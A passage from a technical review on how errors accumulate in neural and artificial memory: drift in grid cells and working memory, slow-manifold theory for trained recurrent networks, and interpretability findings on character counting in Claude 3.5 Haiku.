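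Panichello and colleagues also found that the pull was stronger when participants had more items to remember. In people, it adapted to the statistics of the colors in the experiment. A researcher who measured the drift with one set of colors could therefore make wrong predictions for another set or for more items.

The direction of the drift also depends on what the person is remembering. According to *Sensory-memory interactions via modular structure explain errors in visual working memory*, memories of colors drift toward common values, while memories of orientations and locations drift away from them. Models with a single attractor network reproduce the attraction but not the repulsion. The paper's model adds a sensory network that interacts with the memory network. Colors and orientations can both form a ring, so the ring's shape alone would not predict which way a memory will drift.

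### The grid in darkness

If a grid drifts, its firing fields should blur when researchers average them over several minutes. Pérez-Escobar, Kornienko and colleagues (2016), in *Visual landmarks sharpen grid cell metric and confer context specificity*, report that removing visual landmarks with darkness caused a "profound impairment" of the cells' periodic firing. But darkness also changed the neurons' code for running speed, and border cells, which normally fire near walls, became less confined to them. The blurring could therefore come from diffusion within the grid network, worse velocity input, or weaker correction at the walls.

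An averaged map also looks the same whether the grid drifts or loses its pattern. Waaga and colleagues avoided this problem by decoding position from moment to moment. Four rats foraged in a circular arena 150 centimeters across, first in darkness and then in the light. In the worst stretches of darkness, the decoded position was about 30 centimeters from the rat, compared with about 5 centimeters in the best stretches. Yet the positions decoded from different modules agreed almost as well as in the light. In one session, each module's estimate was only about 1 centimeter farther from the combined estimate in darkness than in the light.

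The modules therefore drifted together, which avoids the sudden jumps in position that independent drift would cause. Waaga and colleagues conclude that mechanisms inside the brain keep the modules coordinated, perhaps through connections between modules or through the hippocampus. A shared velocity error would also move all the modules together, so their coordination does not rule out noisy input as a source of the drift.

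A visible grid pattern can also disappear for reasons other than drift. In Peng and colleagues' homing task, mice searched for a lever and then returned home, and the grid pattern disappeared in the light as well as in the dark. When a mouse reached the lever, its grid shifted to a position fixed relative to the lever. The lever moved between trials, so averaging over trials destroyed the pattern. The relations between pairs of cells survived, with a correlation of 0.89 between foraging and the dark trials.

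Drift in the dark seems to affect direction more than distance. Wen, Sorscher and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments*, recorded from head-fixed mice running along a virtual track. A straight run crosses the triangular lattice of grid fields at some angle. In darkness, this angle drifted in proportion to the square root of the distance run, as diffusion predicts, with a diffusion constant of 1.16 square degrees per meter. If the variance is twice the diffusion constant times the distance, the typical drift after 100 meters is 15°. Grid spacing changed by less than 5 percent over the same distance.

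The grid's orientation also drifted in Peng and colleagues' dark trials, and the drift grew with the length of the search. The drift is unlikely to come from noise inside the grid network. Rotating the lattice of bumps on the sheet of neurons would change which cells fire together, but the firing relations between pairs of cells did not change. A wrong heading signal would rotate the grid on the floor and leave those relations intact. The heading signal may come from an attractor network that diffuses, but then the relevant manifold is the heading ring, and measuring the torus would not predict the error.

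Heading estimates can also have a gain error. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports that in mice without vision or smell, the heading decoded from neurons covered a smaller total angle than the head did. In some sessions, the decoded heading drifted at a speed that correlated with the head's speed. A gain below 1 would produce both effects. It would also fit a result in *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*. When experimenters rotated restrained rats, the cells' preferred directions initially drifted in the direction of rotation. In unrestrained rats, head-direction cells lost their tuning during rotation in the dark. The tuning returned soon after the rotation stopped, even without visual cues, but the preferred directions were randomly offset from the original ones.

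### Walls and landmarks

Walls can limit drift because an animal can use them to work out where it is. Hardcastle, Ganguli and Giocomo (2015), in *Environmental Boundaries as an Error Correction Mechanism for Grid Cells*, measured drift in 91 grid cells from 11 mice exploring a 1-meter-square arena. They analyzed 10,557 trips in which a mouse left an 11-centimeter strip along the walls and later returned to it. For each spike, they divided the distance to the center of the nearest firing field by the average field radius. On trips longer than 60 seconds, this ratio averaged 1.12 in the first 20 seconds after the mouse left the strip and 1.29 in the last 20 seconds before it returned. Only 1.6 percent of shuffled datasets without drift showed such a steep rise over time.

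The average distance from a burst of spikes to the nearest field center grew by about 0.01 centimeters per second. Hardcastle and colleagues estimate that, without correction, such errors would destroy the grid within tens of minutes, which broadly agrees with simulations of attractor networks. But the grid itself probably moved faster than 0.01 centimeters per second. Bursts already lay about 12 centimeters from the nearest center on average, so moving a whole field by 5 centimeters would add only about 1 centimeter to the average. The average grew by that much in 100 seconds, so by this rough calculation the grid had moved about 5 centimeters in that time.

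The average distance would also rise if the fields spread out without moving. To distinguish the two, Hardcastle and colleagues looked at where cells fired as mice entered and left a field. If a field has moved, extra spikes should appear on only one side of it as a mouse crosses, and the recordings matched this pattern. Fields that a mouse crossed within 10 seconds of each other also tended to be shifted in the same direction.

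Random diffusion could also produce the drift that Hardcastle and colleagues call systematic. A grid that has wandered 5 centimeters east by chance will still be about 5 centimeters east a few seconds later, so a persistent displacement does not show that the network has a preferred direction. To establish systematic drift, researchers would have to find drift in the same direction on separate trips that started from the same state.

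How the walls corrected errors depended on which wall the mouse visited. After a visit to the north or south wall, the cells were more accurate along the north–south axis than after a visit to the east or west wall, and the reverse was true along the east–west axis. A general boost in attention at the walls would not produce this difference. Errors also fell after visits in which the mice stayed more than 7 centimeters from the wall, so they did not have to touch it.

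Hardcastle and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding border cells to Burak and Fiete's attractor model. When the simulated mouse is at the east wall, input from the border cells pushes the network's activity toward the states that represent positions along that wall. These states form a line, so the input corrects east–west error but not north–south error.

The connections in that model were set by hand. In *Dynamic self-organized error-correction of grid cells by border cells* (2018), Pollock, Desai and colleagues let the connections form through learning, strengthening each one whenever its border cell and grid cell fired together. They simulated a sheet of 32 × 32 neurons and an animal moving at 1 meter per second for 40 minutes. Without border cells, the mean squared drift of the grid grew linearly with time. With 16 border cells, contact with the walls kept resetting the grid,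 and the drift was far smaller.

This correction can fail when the surroundings change. After 20 minutes, Pollock and colleagues turned the square enclosure into a circle. The grid then drifted faster than it would have without border cells, because the learned connections now pushed it toward the wrong states. It stabilized again as the connections adapted. *Environmental deformations dynamically shift the grid cell spatial metric* makes the related prediction that when an enclosure changes shape, the grid should shift according to the wall the animal last encountered. Averaging over a whole session would hide these shifts and make the grid look distorted.

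*Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, likewise treats boundaries as long-term constraints on the growth of error. The time since the last landmark is therefore at least as important for testing a forecast as the total length of the journey. A rat that meets a wall every 20 seconds may have a small error after an hour, even if the position estimate in its grid network diffuses quickly.

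### Noise in the network or in its input?

Square-root growth alone does not show whether the noise comes from the network or from its velocity input, but a pause in movement can. During the pause, noise inside the network should keep moving the stored position, while noise that comes only with movement should stop.

In *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*, Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) tested this with 30 young adults and 26 older ones. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and held a baton that an experimenter used to lead them along curved paths about 18 meters long. The virtual scene showed distant landmarks that gave direction but not position. Participants estimated the distance and direction back to the start at the end of every path, and on some paths also at three stops along the way.

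Total errors were very similar on paths with and without intermediate stops, although the former took 89 seconds on average and the latter 35. If the variance of the accumulated noise grew with time, the typical error from that noise should have been about 1.6 times as large on the slower paths. In both age groups, a statistical comparison also strongly favored noise that grows with distance over noise that grows with time. Stangl and colleagues conclude that most of the noise enters with the velocity signal, although they do not exclude a smaller contribution from the integrator.

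The mouse data support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In Wen and colleagues' study, the bump of grid activity stayed in roughly the same place when the mice stopped running. In Hardcastle and colleagues' recordings, errors grew nearly twice as much per second on fast trips as on slow ones, as we would expect if the errors depended on distance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

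To separate the other sources of error, Stangl and colleagues fitted a model with terms for gain, leak, a constant bias, accumulating noise and noise in the participant's report. They then calculated how much the squared error would fall if each term had its ideal value:

| Source of error | Reduction in squared error if removed |
|---|---|
| Accumulating noise | 50–55% |
| Velocity gain | 25–26% |
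| Noise in reported distance | 14–15% |
| Noise in reported direction | 12–13% |
| Leak | Under 3% |
| Constant bias | Under 3% |

The figures need not add up to 100 percent because the model is nonlinear. Older adults had a larger leak and more accumulating noise than young adults, but only the accumulating noise contributed significantly more to their errors than to young adults' errors.

The small share for leak contradicts earlier studies, which had attributed human errors mainly to leaky integration or a biased estimate of speed. Stangl and colleagues give two possible reasons. The earlier models had fewer terms, so errors from other sources may have been counted as leak. Participants in the earlier studies also only watched movement on a screen, without the signals from muscles and the inner ear that come with walking. If the second explanation is right, both results could be correct,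 since leak or gain errors may be larger when movement cues are poor.

A person can also know the way home and still walk it badly. *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease* discusses this problem in the triangle-completion task, where people walk two sides of a triangle and try to return along the third. Errors in the distance walked grow logarithmically with the length of the outward path, while errors in angle stay about the same. Neither pattern matches the square-root growth expected from simple diffusion. Because people respond only once, at the end of each path, it is hard to tell whether an error arose on the way out, in calculating the return or in walking it.

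Stangl and colleagues collected four responses on each path, which helps separate reporting noise from accumulated noise, because reporting noise depends on the distance or angle that the participant reports, while accumulated noise depends on the length of the path. Removing reporting noise from their model made the fit much worse, and hurt it more than replacing the accumulating noise with constant noise did. Experiments that don't account for reporting errors could therefore easily misjudge the integrator.

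### Was the geometry measured before the errors?

Stangl and colleagues tested a forecast for longer journeys by fitting the model to the first three stops on each path and using it to predict responses at the fourth. It predicted them better than the simpler models did. But they estimated the gain, leak and noise from people's answers and did not measure neural activity. Panichello and colleagues likewise inferred the pull toward certain colors from people's and monkeys' reports.

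For a stricter test, researchers could use Burak and Fiete's formula to calculate a circuit's minimum diffusion from its tuning curves and compare it with the drift in the same animal. None of these experiments did so. Wen and colleagues took their diffusion constant from the drift itself, and Hardcastle and colleagues measured the growth of error directly from the spikes. Wimmer and colleagues came closer, since they used the attractor model to predict how neural activity would relate to eye movements. But they predicted the pattern of the errors, and a researcher would still have needed the activity on each trial to predict which way the eyes would miss.

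Peng and colleagues' 2025 experiment has the same limitation, although they fixed the geometry in advance. They trained a decoder on a mouse's grid cells during ordinary foraging, when the mouse's position on the floor could be matched to a position on the torus, then applied it to the homing task in darkness, in 24 sessions from seven mice. The grid's rotation during the search correlated with the direction the mouse later took home. The grid therefore contained information about the error before the mouse made it. But the decoder needed recordings from the same trial, so the foraging data alone could not have predicted whether a particular mouse would miss to the left or to the right.

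The best forecast from geometry comes from Wen and colleagues, who predicted how grid cells would fire in a new arrangement of landmarks. Mice ran through 12 virtual environments that contained the same five landmarks in different places. Using 11 of the environments, the researchers found the average position of the activity bump on the torus at each landmark. They then simulated a bump that drifted with the measured diffusion constant and was pulled weakly toward these positions whenever the mouse came within 50 centimeters of a landmark. The simulation predicted the cells' firing in the twelfth environment better than chance, and best for the cells with the most stable firing. The test covered 91 grid cells from three mice.

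Even here, the landmarks did not fully determine the grid. In a related experiment, a mouse ran through the same environment twice, with other environments in between, and its grid cells formed a different map about half the time. The bump's path depended on where it had been before, so a forecast would need to include those earlier positions.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the distorted map led to wrong behavior. Mice learned to lick for water at an unmarked place on a track, and the researchers then moved some of the landmarks by 35 centimeters. The position decoded from the grid cells shifted and did not recover, but the mice were as accurate as before in fewer than 10 trials. They still seemed to need this part of the brain, because silencing it impaired their performance. Wen and colleagues suggest that a downstream region quickly learned to decode the distorted map, and a simulated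 decoder with a fast learning rule could do this. Using the grid map and a fixed decoder to predict where the mice would lick would have given wrong answers after the first few trials.

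## Does the flow on a manifold predict errors in trained recurrent networks?

In a trained recurrent network, unlike in the animal experiments, researchers can read the activity of every unit, start the network in any state, and run it without input for as long as they like. This lets them measure the *flow* on a manifold, the direction and speed at which activity moves along it without input. A theory from 2024 links the flow to memory errors after short delays and in the long run.

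### A line attractor with two neurons

An exact continuous attractor is *structurally unstable*, meaning that almost any change to its equations, however small, destroys the continuum of resting states. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues point out in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) that synapses fluctuate constantly and that noisy training cannot reach the exact solution. So neither a brain nor a trained network should contain an exact continuous attractor.

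Their simplest example has two neurons that inhibit each other. With w as the strength of the inhibition, the equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁)

When w is exactly 1, the network is at rest wherever the two activities are non-negative and add up to 1. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, for instance, the first neuron receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the second receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which replaces what each loses to decay. These resting states form a line, so the network can store any number from −1 to 1 as the difference x₁ − x₂.

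*Eigenvalues* give the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink. This network has two. One is −2, for displacements off the line, which shrink by 86 percent in one unit of time. The other is 0, for displacements along the line, so a stored value stays where it is.

Now suppose both inhibitory weights weaken from 1 to 0.99. The eigenvalues become −1.99 and −0.01, and the only resting state left is the one in which both neurons are equally active, which represents a stored value of zero. Every other stored value decays toward zero. A stored 0.8 becomes 0.72 after 10 time units and 0.29 after 100. If training used delays of up to 10 time units and tolerated errors of 0.1, this network would pass every training trial but fail badly at a delay of 100.

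Strengthening the weights to 1.01 has the opposite effect. The second eigenvalue becomes +0.01, and stored values move away from zero until one neuron falls silent. A stored 0.1 takes about 230 time units to reach the end of the line. The network has a stable resting state at each end and an unstable one in the middle. Ságodi and colleagues calculated that small random changes to the weights leave one resting state with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4.

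If the stored values are spread evenly from −1 to 1, both altered networks end with the same average error, 0.5. But the network with the stronger weights still holds the sign of the original value, while the other retains no information about that value.

### What survives a small change

Nearly all the resting states disappear, but a line very close to the original remains. With weights of 0.99, activity quickly settles onto the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.005 and then moves slowly along it.

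Ságodi and colleagues explain this with Neil Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem. The theorem applies to a smooth system with a continuous attractor that has limited extent and strongly attracts nearby activity at every point. If the change to the system is small enough, an attracting manifold of the same shape survives close to the old one. Activity on this slow manifold stays on it, though it may leave at an end if the manifold has one. The speed of the flow along the manifold is proportional to the size of the change.

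On a ring, the theorem allows only two typical outcomes. Either stable and unstable resting points alternate around the ring, or there are no resting points and the activity circulates forever. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the connections in a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, and the ring of resting states broke into 2 to 12 resting points. When they made the same change larger or smaller, the number of points stayed the same over a range of sizes. Memories therefore drift at a speed set by the size of the change, toward endpoints set by its pattern.

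The theorem also has a converse. If the fastest flow on a slow manifold has speed η, a change to the system no larger than η can turn the manifold back into an exact continuous attractor. The flow's top speed therefore measures how far a network is from having an exact attractor.

The manifold must attract nearby activity, and a picture of the manifold does not show whether it does. Ságodi and colleagues also examined networks built by a method that places resting points on a ring. In one of them, activity disturbed within the plane of the ring returned to the ring, but disturbances of only 0.00001 out of that plane typically grew, and the activity left the ring.

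### Two predictions about errors

The short-run prediction is a bound:

average error after time t ≤ t × (top speed of the flow)

The proof is that no stored value can travel farther than the top speed multiplied by the time. In the two-neuron network with weights of 0.99, the top speed is about 0.01 per time unit, so the average error after 10 time units is at most 0.1. The actual average is 0.048. After 1,000 time units, the bound is 10, but the line is only 2 units long, so the bound is no longer useful.

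Long-run errors depend instead on the stable points. With N stable points spaced evenly around a ring, each stored angle moves to the nearest one, so the largest error is 180°/N and the average is 90°/N. If the activity keeps circulating around the ring, the error can reach 180°.

Two invented rings show how these predictions fit together. On both, the flow has a top speed of 0.0005 radians (about 0.03°) per step, and its speed rises and falls as a sine wave between resting points. One ring has 4 stable points and the other has 16. Without noise, their average errors are:

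| Time | Upper bound | 4 stable points | 16 stable points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 steps | 7.3° | 4.6° | 3.8° |
| 2,048 steps | 59° | 21° | 5.6° |
| Long run | None | 22.5° | 5.6° |

Testing these networks only at 256 steps would show little difference between them, but a map of the flow would show that one gets much worse on longer inputs while the other hardly changes.

### The test on trained networks

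Ságodi and colleagues tested the theory on trained networks. Some were simple recurrent networks with one of three activation functions (ReLU, tanh or rectified tanh). The others were LSTMs and GRUs, which have learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. They trained ten networks of each type at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units), but halved the number of units in the LSTMs to keep the number of parameters similar.

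There were two main tasks. In one, the network received a starting angle and a smoothly varying angular velocity, and had to report the current angle at each of 256 steps. In the other, which had 512-step trials, it received an angle briefly and had to hold it through a delay of 50 to 400 steps, then report it after a cue. The second task copies the eye-movement experiments on monkeys. Training consisted of 5,000 updates on freshly generated trials, with noise added to the hidden state at every step. The analysis covered only networks whose normalized squared error was below 1 percent.

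To find each slow manifold, the researchers followed these steps:

1. They ran 1,024 noise-free simulations that began with inputs from the task and continued for 16 times the length of a trial.
2. They kept the parts of each simulation in which the activity moved at less than a thousandth of its highest speed.
3. From these slow states, they selected the ones whose outputs lay closest to the target circle and fitted a smooth closed curve through them.
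4. They measured the direction of the flow at 1,024 points on the curve. Where the flow on both sides points toward a spot, there is a stable resting point, and where it points away, there is an unstable one.

Every network that learned its task well had a slow manifold with the shape the task required. Most often, this was a ring with alternating stable and unstable points. Less often, it was a slow torus on which the activity kept cycling. In the example networks, one eigenvalue stayed close to zero along the whole ring while the next was clearly negative, as the theorem requires.

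Ságodi and colleagues tested the error predictions on the velocity task. At 256 steps, the average memory error was within the bound. In the long run, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of resting points. Networks that performed equally well at the training length could behave very differently later, and the number of resting points accounted for the difference. LSTMs and GRUs followed the same pattern, as did networks that tracked two angles at once, whose slow manifolds were tori.

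The flow distinguishes between networks that a test at the training length cannot tell apart, a requirement that most of the animal studies did not meet. It is less clear that this counts as a forecast, because the researchers found the manifolds by running the networks for 16 times the length of a trial, far beyond the training range. However, measuring the flow at a given point takes only one step, so a method that found the ring from trials of normal length could make the same prediction.

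The link between stable points and long-run error also follows partly from how the error was calculated. Ságodi and colleagues used the direction of the flow to work out where each angle would end up, and angles don't move far on a ring with more stable points. Long simulations provide independent evidence, since they did end at the stable points the method had found.

### How tight the bound is and what it leaves out

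Ságodi and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case that is tightest at short times, but they do not report how far it is from the measured errors. On the invented rings, the bound is 1.6 to 1.9 times the true error at 256 steps and 3 to 10 times at 2,048. The gap can be much larger. If the flow is fast on a tenth of the ring and almost zero elsewhere, the bound is about ten times too high from the start.

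The top speed also leaves out most of the information in the flow. A full map of the flow predicts which way each stored angle will drift and where it will stop. If a ring has stable points at 0° and 90° and an unstable point at 45°, a stored 40° should drift down to 0° and a stored 50° should drift up to 90°. The published comparisons average over all angles, so they do not test these predictions.

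The bound leaves out two sources of error. One is noise, since the flow describes where activity goes when nothing disturbs it. The other is the response to input. A network with the wrong gain can have no flow when the input is off and still make large errors while integrating. The theory deals with holding a value, which is only part of path integration.

It also doesn't cover good memories that work in an entirely different way. Ságodi and colleagues give four conditions under which a network must be close to a continuous attractor: activity corresponds smoothly to the stored value, drift is slow, and the memory tolerates noise in both the activity and the connections. They added noise to the activity during training, which probably helped produce networks that meet these conditions.

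### When a flatter manifold does worse

*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where the network with the flattest manifold does not have the best memory, so memory depends on more than slow flow.

*Divisive normalization*, a common operation in the brain, divides the response of each neuron in a pool by the pool's activity. The network in the study has an excitatory group that stores the value and an inhibitory group that tracks overall activity. At each step, the network divides the input to every excitatory unit by a small constant plus the activity of its paired inhibitory unit. The divisor rises with activity, which prevents runaway excitation.

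Gu and colleagues trained these networks, along with GRUs and LSTMs, on versions of the same two tasks. On velocity integration, the top speed of the flow was substantially lower in the divisive networks than in the GRUs and LSTMs. That comparison includes only networks with a usable ring, which they define loosely as slow states covering at least a quarter of all angles. About 90 percent of the divisive networks qualified, but fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs did.

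In a more informative comparison, Gu and colleagues replaced division with subtraction and changed nothing else in the network. On velocity integration, the subtractive networks were about as accurate as the divisive ones in ordinary tests, and sometimes slightly better. But the subtractive networks' rings had broken up into many stable resting points, while the divisive networks had few. Gu and colleagues then ran the networks for 2,048 steps, eight times the training length. The divisive networks' error kept growing, while the error of the subtractive networks, the GRUs and the LSTMs leveled off.

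The proposed explanation is diffusion, which nothing opposes on a flat ring. Stable resting points limit this diffusion but cause a small initial shift, as the stable colors do in human memory.

A flat ring with a diffusion coefficient of 0.05 square degrees per step would have a typical error of 5° after 256 steps and 14° after 2,048. A ring with 12 deep, evenly spaced stable points would have a typical error of about 9° once its values had settled, and noise would add little to it. The flat ring would be more accurate for the first 750 steps and less accurate after that. A forecast based only on the speed of the flow would rank the two networks correctly at the training length of 256 steps but wrongly at 2,048.

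Diffusion may not be the whole explanation, because a small gain error would also accumulate over a longer path. The delay task controls for this because it has no velocity input. In that task, the divisive and subtractive networks had nearly identical resting points and, as the theory predicts, their errors grew in nearly the same way over 2,048 steps.

How researchers classify resting points also affects what they can predict. In a network that runs in discrete steps, each step multiplies a small displacement by some factor, and a factor of exactly 1 leaves its size unchanged. Gu and colleagues call a resting point "marginal" if its largest factor is within 0.001 of 1. But a factor of 0.999 removes 23 percent of a displacement in 256 steps and 87 percent in 2,048, so a point can count as marginal and still pull nearby values most of the way toward it before the end of the long test. Longer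 forecasts would need a smaller tolerance.

### Networks that track a position

Navigation networks face the same problem in two dimensions. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells*, trained a network of 1,800 units to track position on paths of only 10 steps in a 1-square-meter arena. They also constrained the network's response to velocity so that, at any given place, steps of equal length on the floor would move the activity by equal distances, whatever their direction.

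Xu and colleagues proved that if every position is an exact resting state and the requirement holds, then the activity at each position has two neutral directions, along which each step multiplies a displacement by exactly 1. Training can only approximate this ideal. Paths of 10 steps are a weak test of the approximation, since a factor of 0.999 per step would shrink a displacement by 1 percent over 10 steps but by 39 percent over 500.

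One remedy for such drift is *re-encoding*, which decodes the position from the activity and then resets the activity to the exact code for that position. In this network, the decoder would choose the best match from a 40 × 40 grid of positions spaced 2.5 centimeters apart. Re-encoding after every step would therefore remove any drift of less than about 1.25 centimeters along each axis, as stable resting points do, but it would also erase real movements that small.

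A different modification appears in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*. They add what they call a leak, although it does not make a stored position decay. At each step, the new state is a mixture of the old state and the usual update:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × update

The leak leaves every resting state where it was, because at rest the update equals the old state and so does any mixture of the two. It does slow the activity, since it multiplies the drift per step by α. With the same connections and an α of 0.95, drift would slow by only 5 percent. The leak's main effect is to smooth out rapid fluctuations.

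On test paths of 20 steps, the average position error was 5.05 centimeters with the leak and 5.50 without it. At 50 steps, the network with the leak again had the smaller error, 4.44 centimeters. These comparisons used three randomly chosen paths, and the error was smaller on the longer ones, so differences between paths may matter as much as the leak. The leak's advantage was clearer when Zhang and colleagues added stronger noise to the velocity input. The leaky networks also had a more distinct torus, but without a measurement of the flow we cannot tell whether the torus was related to their accuracy.

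The longest extrapolation is in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018). Cueva and Wei trained networks of 100 units on 500-step paths in square, triangular and hexagonal arenas. The networks received only speed and direction, with no landmarks. Their error still remained stable over paths at least 10,000 times as long as the training paths, so a forecast of failure beyond 500 steps would have been wrong.

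A simulated animal has to turn when it reaches a wall, and the networks had learned to use these turns to help estimate its position. Without wall contact, the squared error grew at a roughly constant rate, as diffusion predicts. It fell after contact, and more frequent contact reduced it further. Hardcastle and colleagues had found a similar correction in mice, but in these networks it emerged from training without anyone designing it.

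This correction would not appear in a flow measured with the input switched off, because it arrives through the input. We could use the flow and the noise to predict how fast the error grows between walls, but to predict the error over a whole journey, we would also need to know how often the network meets a wall and how strongly it responds.

A larger arena would be a harder test than a longer path. The network would go longer without correction, and when it turned at a wall, it might adjust its estimate toward where the wall stood in training. Cueva and Wei tested their networks on longer paths within the same arenas, so their result does not show what would happen in a larger one. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the arena and found the most regular grids when its sides were about 200 centimeters long, but that comparison did not measure the error in position.

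Gu and colleagues also tried to train the Autoformer, a transformer that looks for repeating patterns in a sequence, on their memory tasks. It failed to learn at any of four learning rates. Even if it had learned, they could not have analyzed it in the same way, because it has no recurrent state and therefore no flow of this kind to measure.

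## How do transformers represent counts and positions?

To study counting in a transformer, researchers trace how the model computes a count at each token and how later layers use it. The most detailed account is of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

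Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. About a third of the way through the network, other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain on the current line. Near the end, the model compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

### Adding up token lengths

A token's embedding already contains information about the token's length in characters. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens of the same length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle. The heads add up these lengths along a line, starting from the *newline*, the token that ended the previous line.

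A simplified head shows the principle. Each token since the newline gets a fixed share α of the attention, and the newline gets whatever is left. The newline adds nothing to the output, while every other token adds an amount proportional to its length. The result is

output = α × (characters since the newline)

If α is 0.05 and the line holds three tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters, the newline gets 0.85 of the attention and the output is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. The newline's share reaches zero after 20 tokens, so this head works only on lines of up to 1/α tokens.

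In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads help count the characters in different parts of a line. For about the first four tokens, one head in the first layer attends only to the newline, and its output favors counts of 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output defaults to a count of about 40, roughly the length of eight average tokens. Short tokens lower this estimate and long ones raise it. This head's output alone would barely differ between a line of 60 characters and one of 100, but other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points.

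The combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLP layers do. Because the count depends on attention to the newline, text that attracts this attention instead, such as the characters "@@", can disrupt the count.

### A curve through six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues measured the count manifold for counts from 1 to 150, the greatest line width in their passages. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance among the average activations. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way through the other three.

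The linear probe with an R² of 0.985 predicts the count from the residual stream after the second layer. A set of 150 probes at the same depth, one for each count, has a typical error of about 5 characters. That would be enough to get the aluminum example wrong, because the word is only one character too long for the line. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also described the curve in terms of *features*. These are directions in the activations that a separate network learns so that it can reconstruct any one activation from a few of them. Among 10 million features, they found ten that vary smoothly with the character count. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. On the word just before "aluminum", for example, one active feature covers counts of about 35 to 55 and another covers 45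 to 65. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between their peaks.

The ten features alone reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature. Feature sets of other sizes gave very similar ranges, so the pattern does not depend on one particular set. The features also helped the researchers work out what to measure. They had made little progress with probes at first, partly because they did not know that character count and line width were separate quantities in the model.

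### Why the curve ripples

A model could represent the 150 counts as points on a curve that bends through several dimensions, because these points can be at similar distances from the origin and still lie far apart from each other. Giving each count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions of the residual stream, which also carries other information. If the model instead stored the count along a single direction, with a fixed step per character, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and transformers rescale their activations in a way that removes most differences in length. Smaller steps would keep the vectors short, but noise would then blur neighboring counts.

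The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the bending makes the cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts fall below zero as the counts get farther apart, then rise above zero again. This side effect is called *ringing*.

Gurnee and colleagues explain ringing with counts placed on a circle, which has no ends to complicate matters. A small version has 12 counts. Suppose each count should have a similarity of 0.5 to its two neighbors and 0 to all the others. The similarity matrix then has 12 rows and 12 columns, and its first row is

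1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5

Every other row contains the same numbers, shifted along by one place each time. Vectors with exactly these similarities need 11 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the matrix's five leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of it. On a circle these patterns are waves. One is constant, two rise and fall once around the circle, and two do so twice. With only these waves, the similarity of two counts d steps apart is

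0.23 + 0.43 cos(30° × d) + 0.34 cos(60° × d)

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| In three dimensions | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

The slow waves cannot form a narrow peak without overshooting. In five dimensions, the similarity is negative at three and four steps and positive again at five and six.

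The table also shows that neighboring counts are harder to tell apart in fewer dimensions. In three dimensions, neighbors have a similarity of 0.91, so a small amount of noise could turn one count into the next. A longer range has the same effect. If five dimensions held 24 counts instead of 12, the similarity of neighbors would rise from 0.77 to 0.93. A model with a fixed number of dimensions can therefore extend its range only by losing resolution. The wider features at large counts suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku loses most of its resolution there.

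Ripples can arise without a counting task. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in its similarity matrix. Researchers have found similar shapes in language models' representations of colors and dates. An early example is GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, whose learned vectors for token position form a rippled helix.

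### Comparing the count with the line's width

At each newline, the model represents the length of the line that just ended as a point on a curve much like the count curve. To estimate the space left on the current line, it has to compare a point on this curve with a point on the count curve. The heads that do this are called *boundary heads*.

In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a line width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices, which determine its attention scores, raise the highest similarity to nearly 1 and shift it so that each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

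Gurnee and colleagues describe the head as "twisting" the count curve. If counts and widths lay on a circle, with 2° per character, rotating the queries by 10° would move every count forward by five characters. The same rotation would work for every width, so a count of 45 would match a width of 50, and a count of 75 a width of 80. A one-dimensional code could not do this, because multiplying the count by the width gives a score that keeps growing after the line is full.

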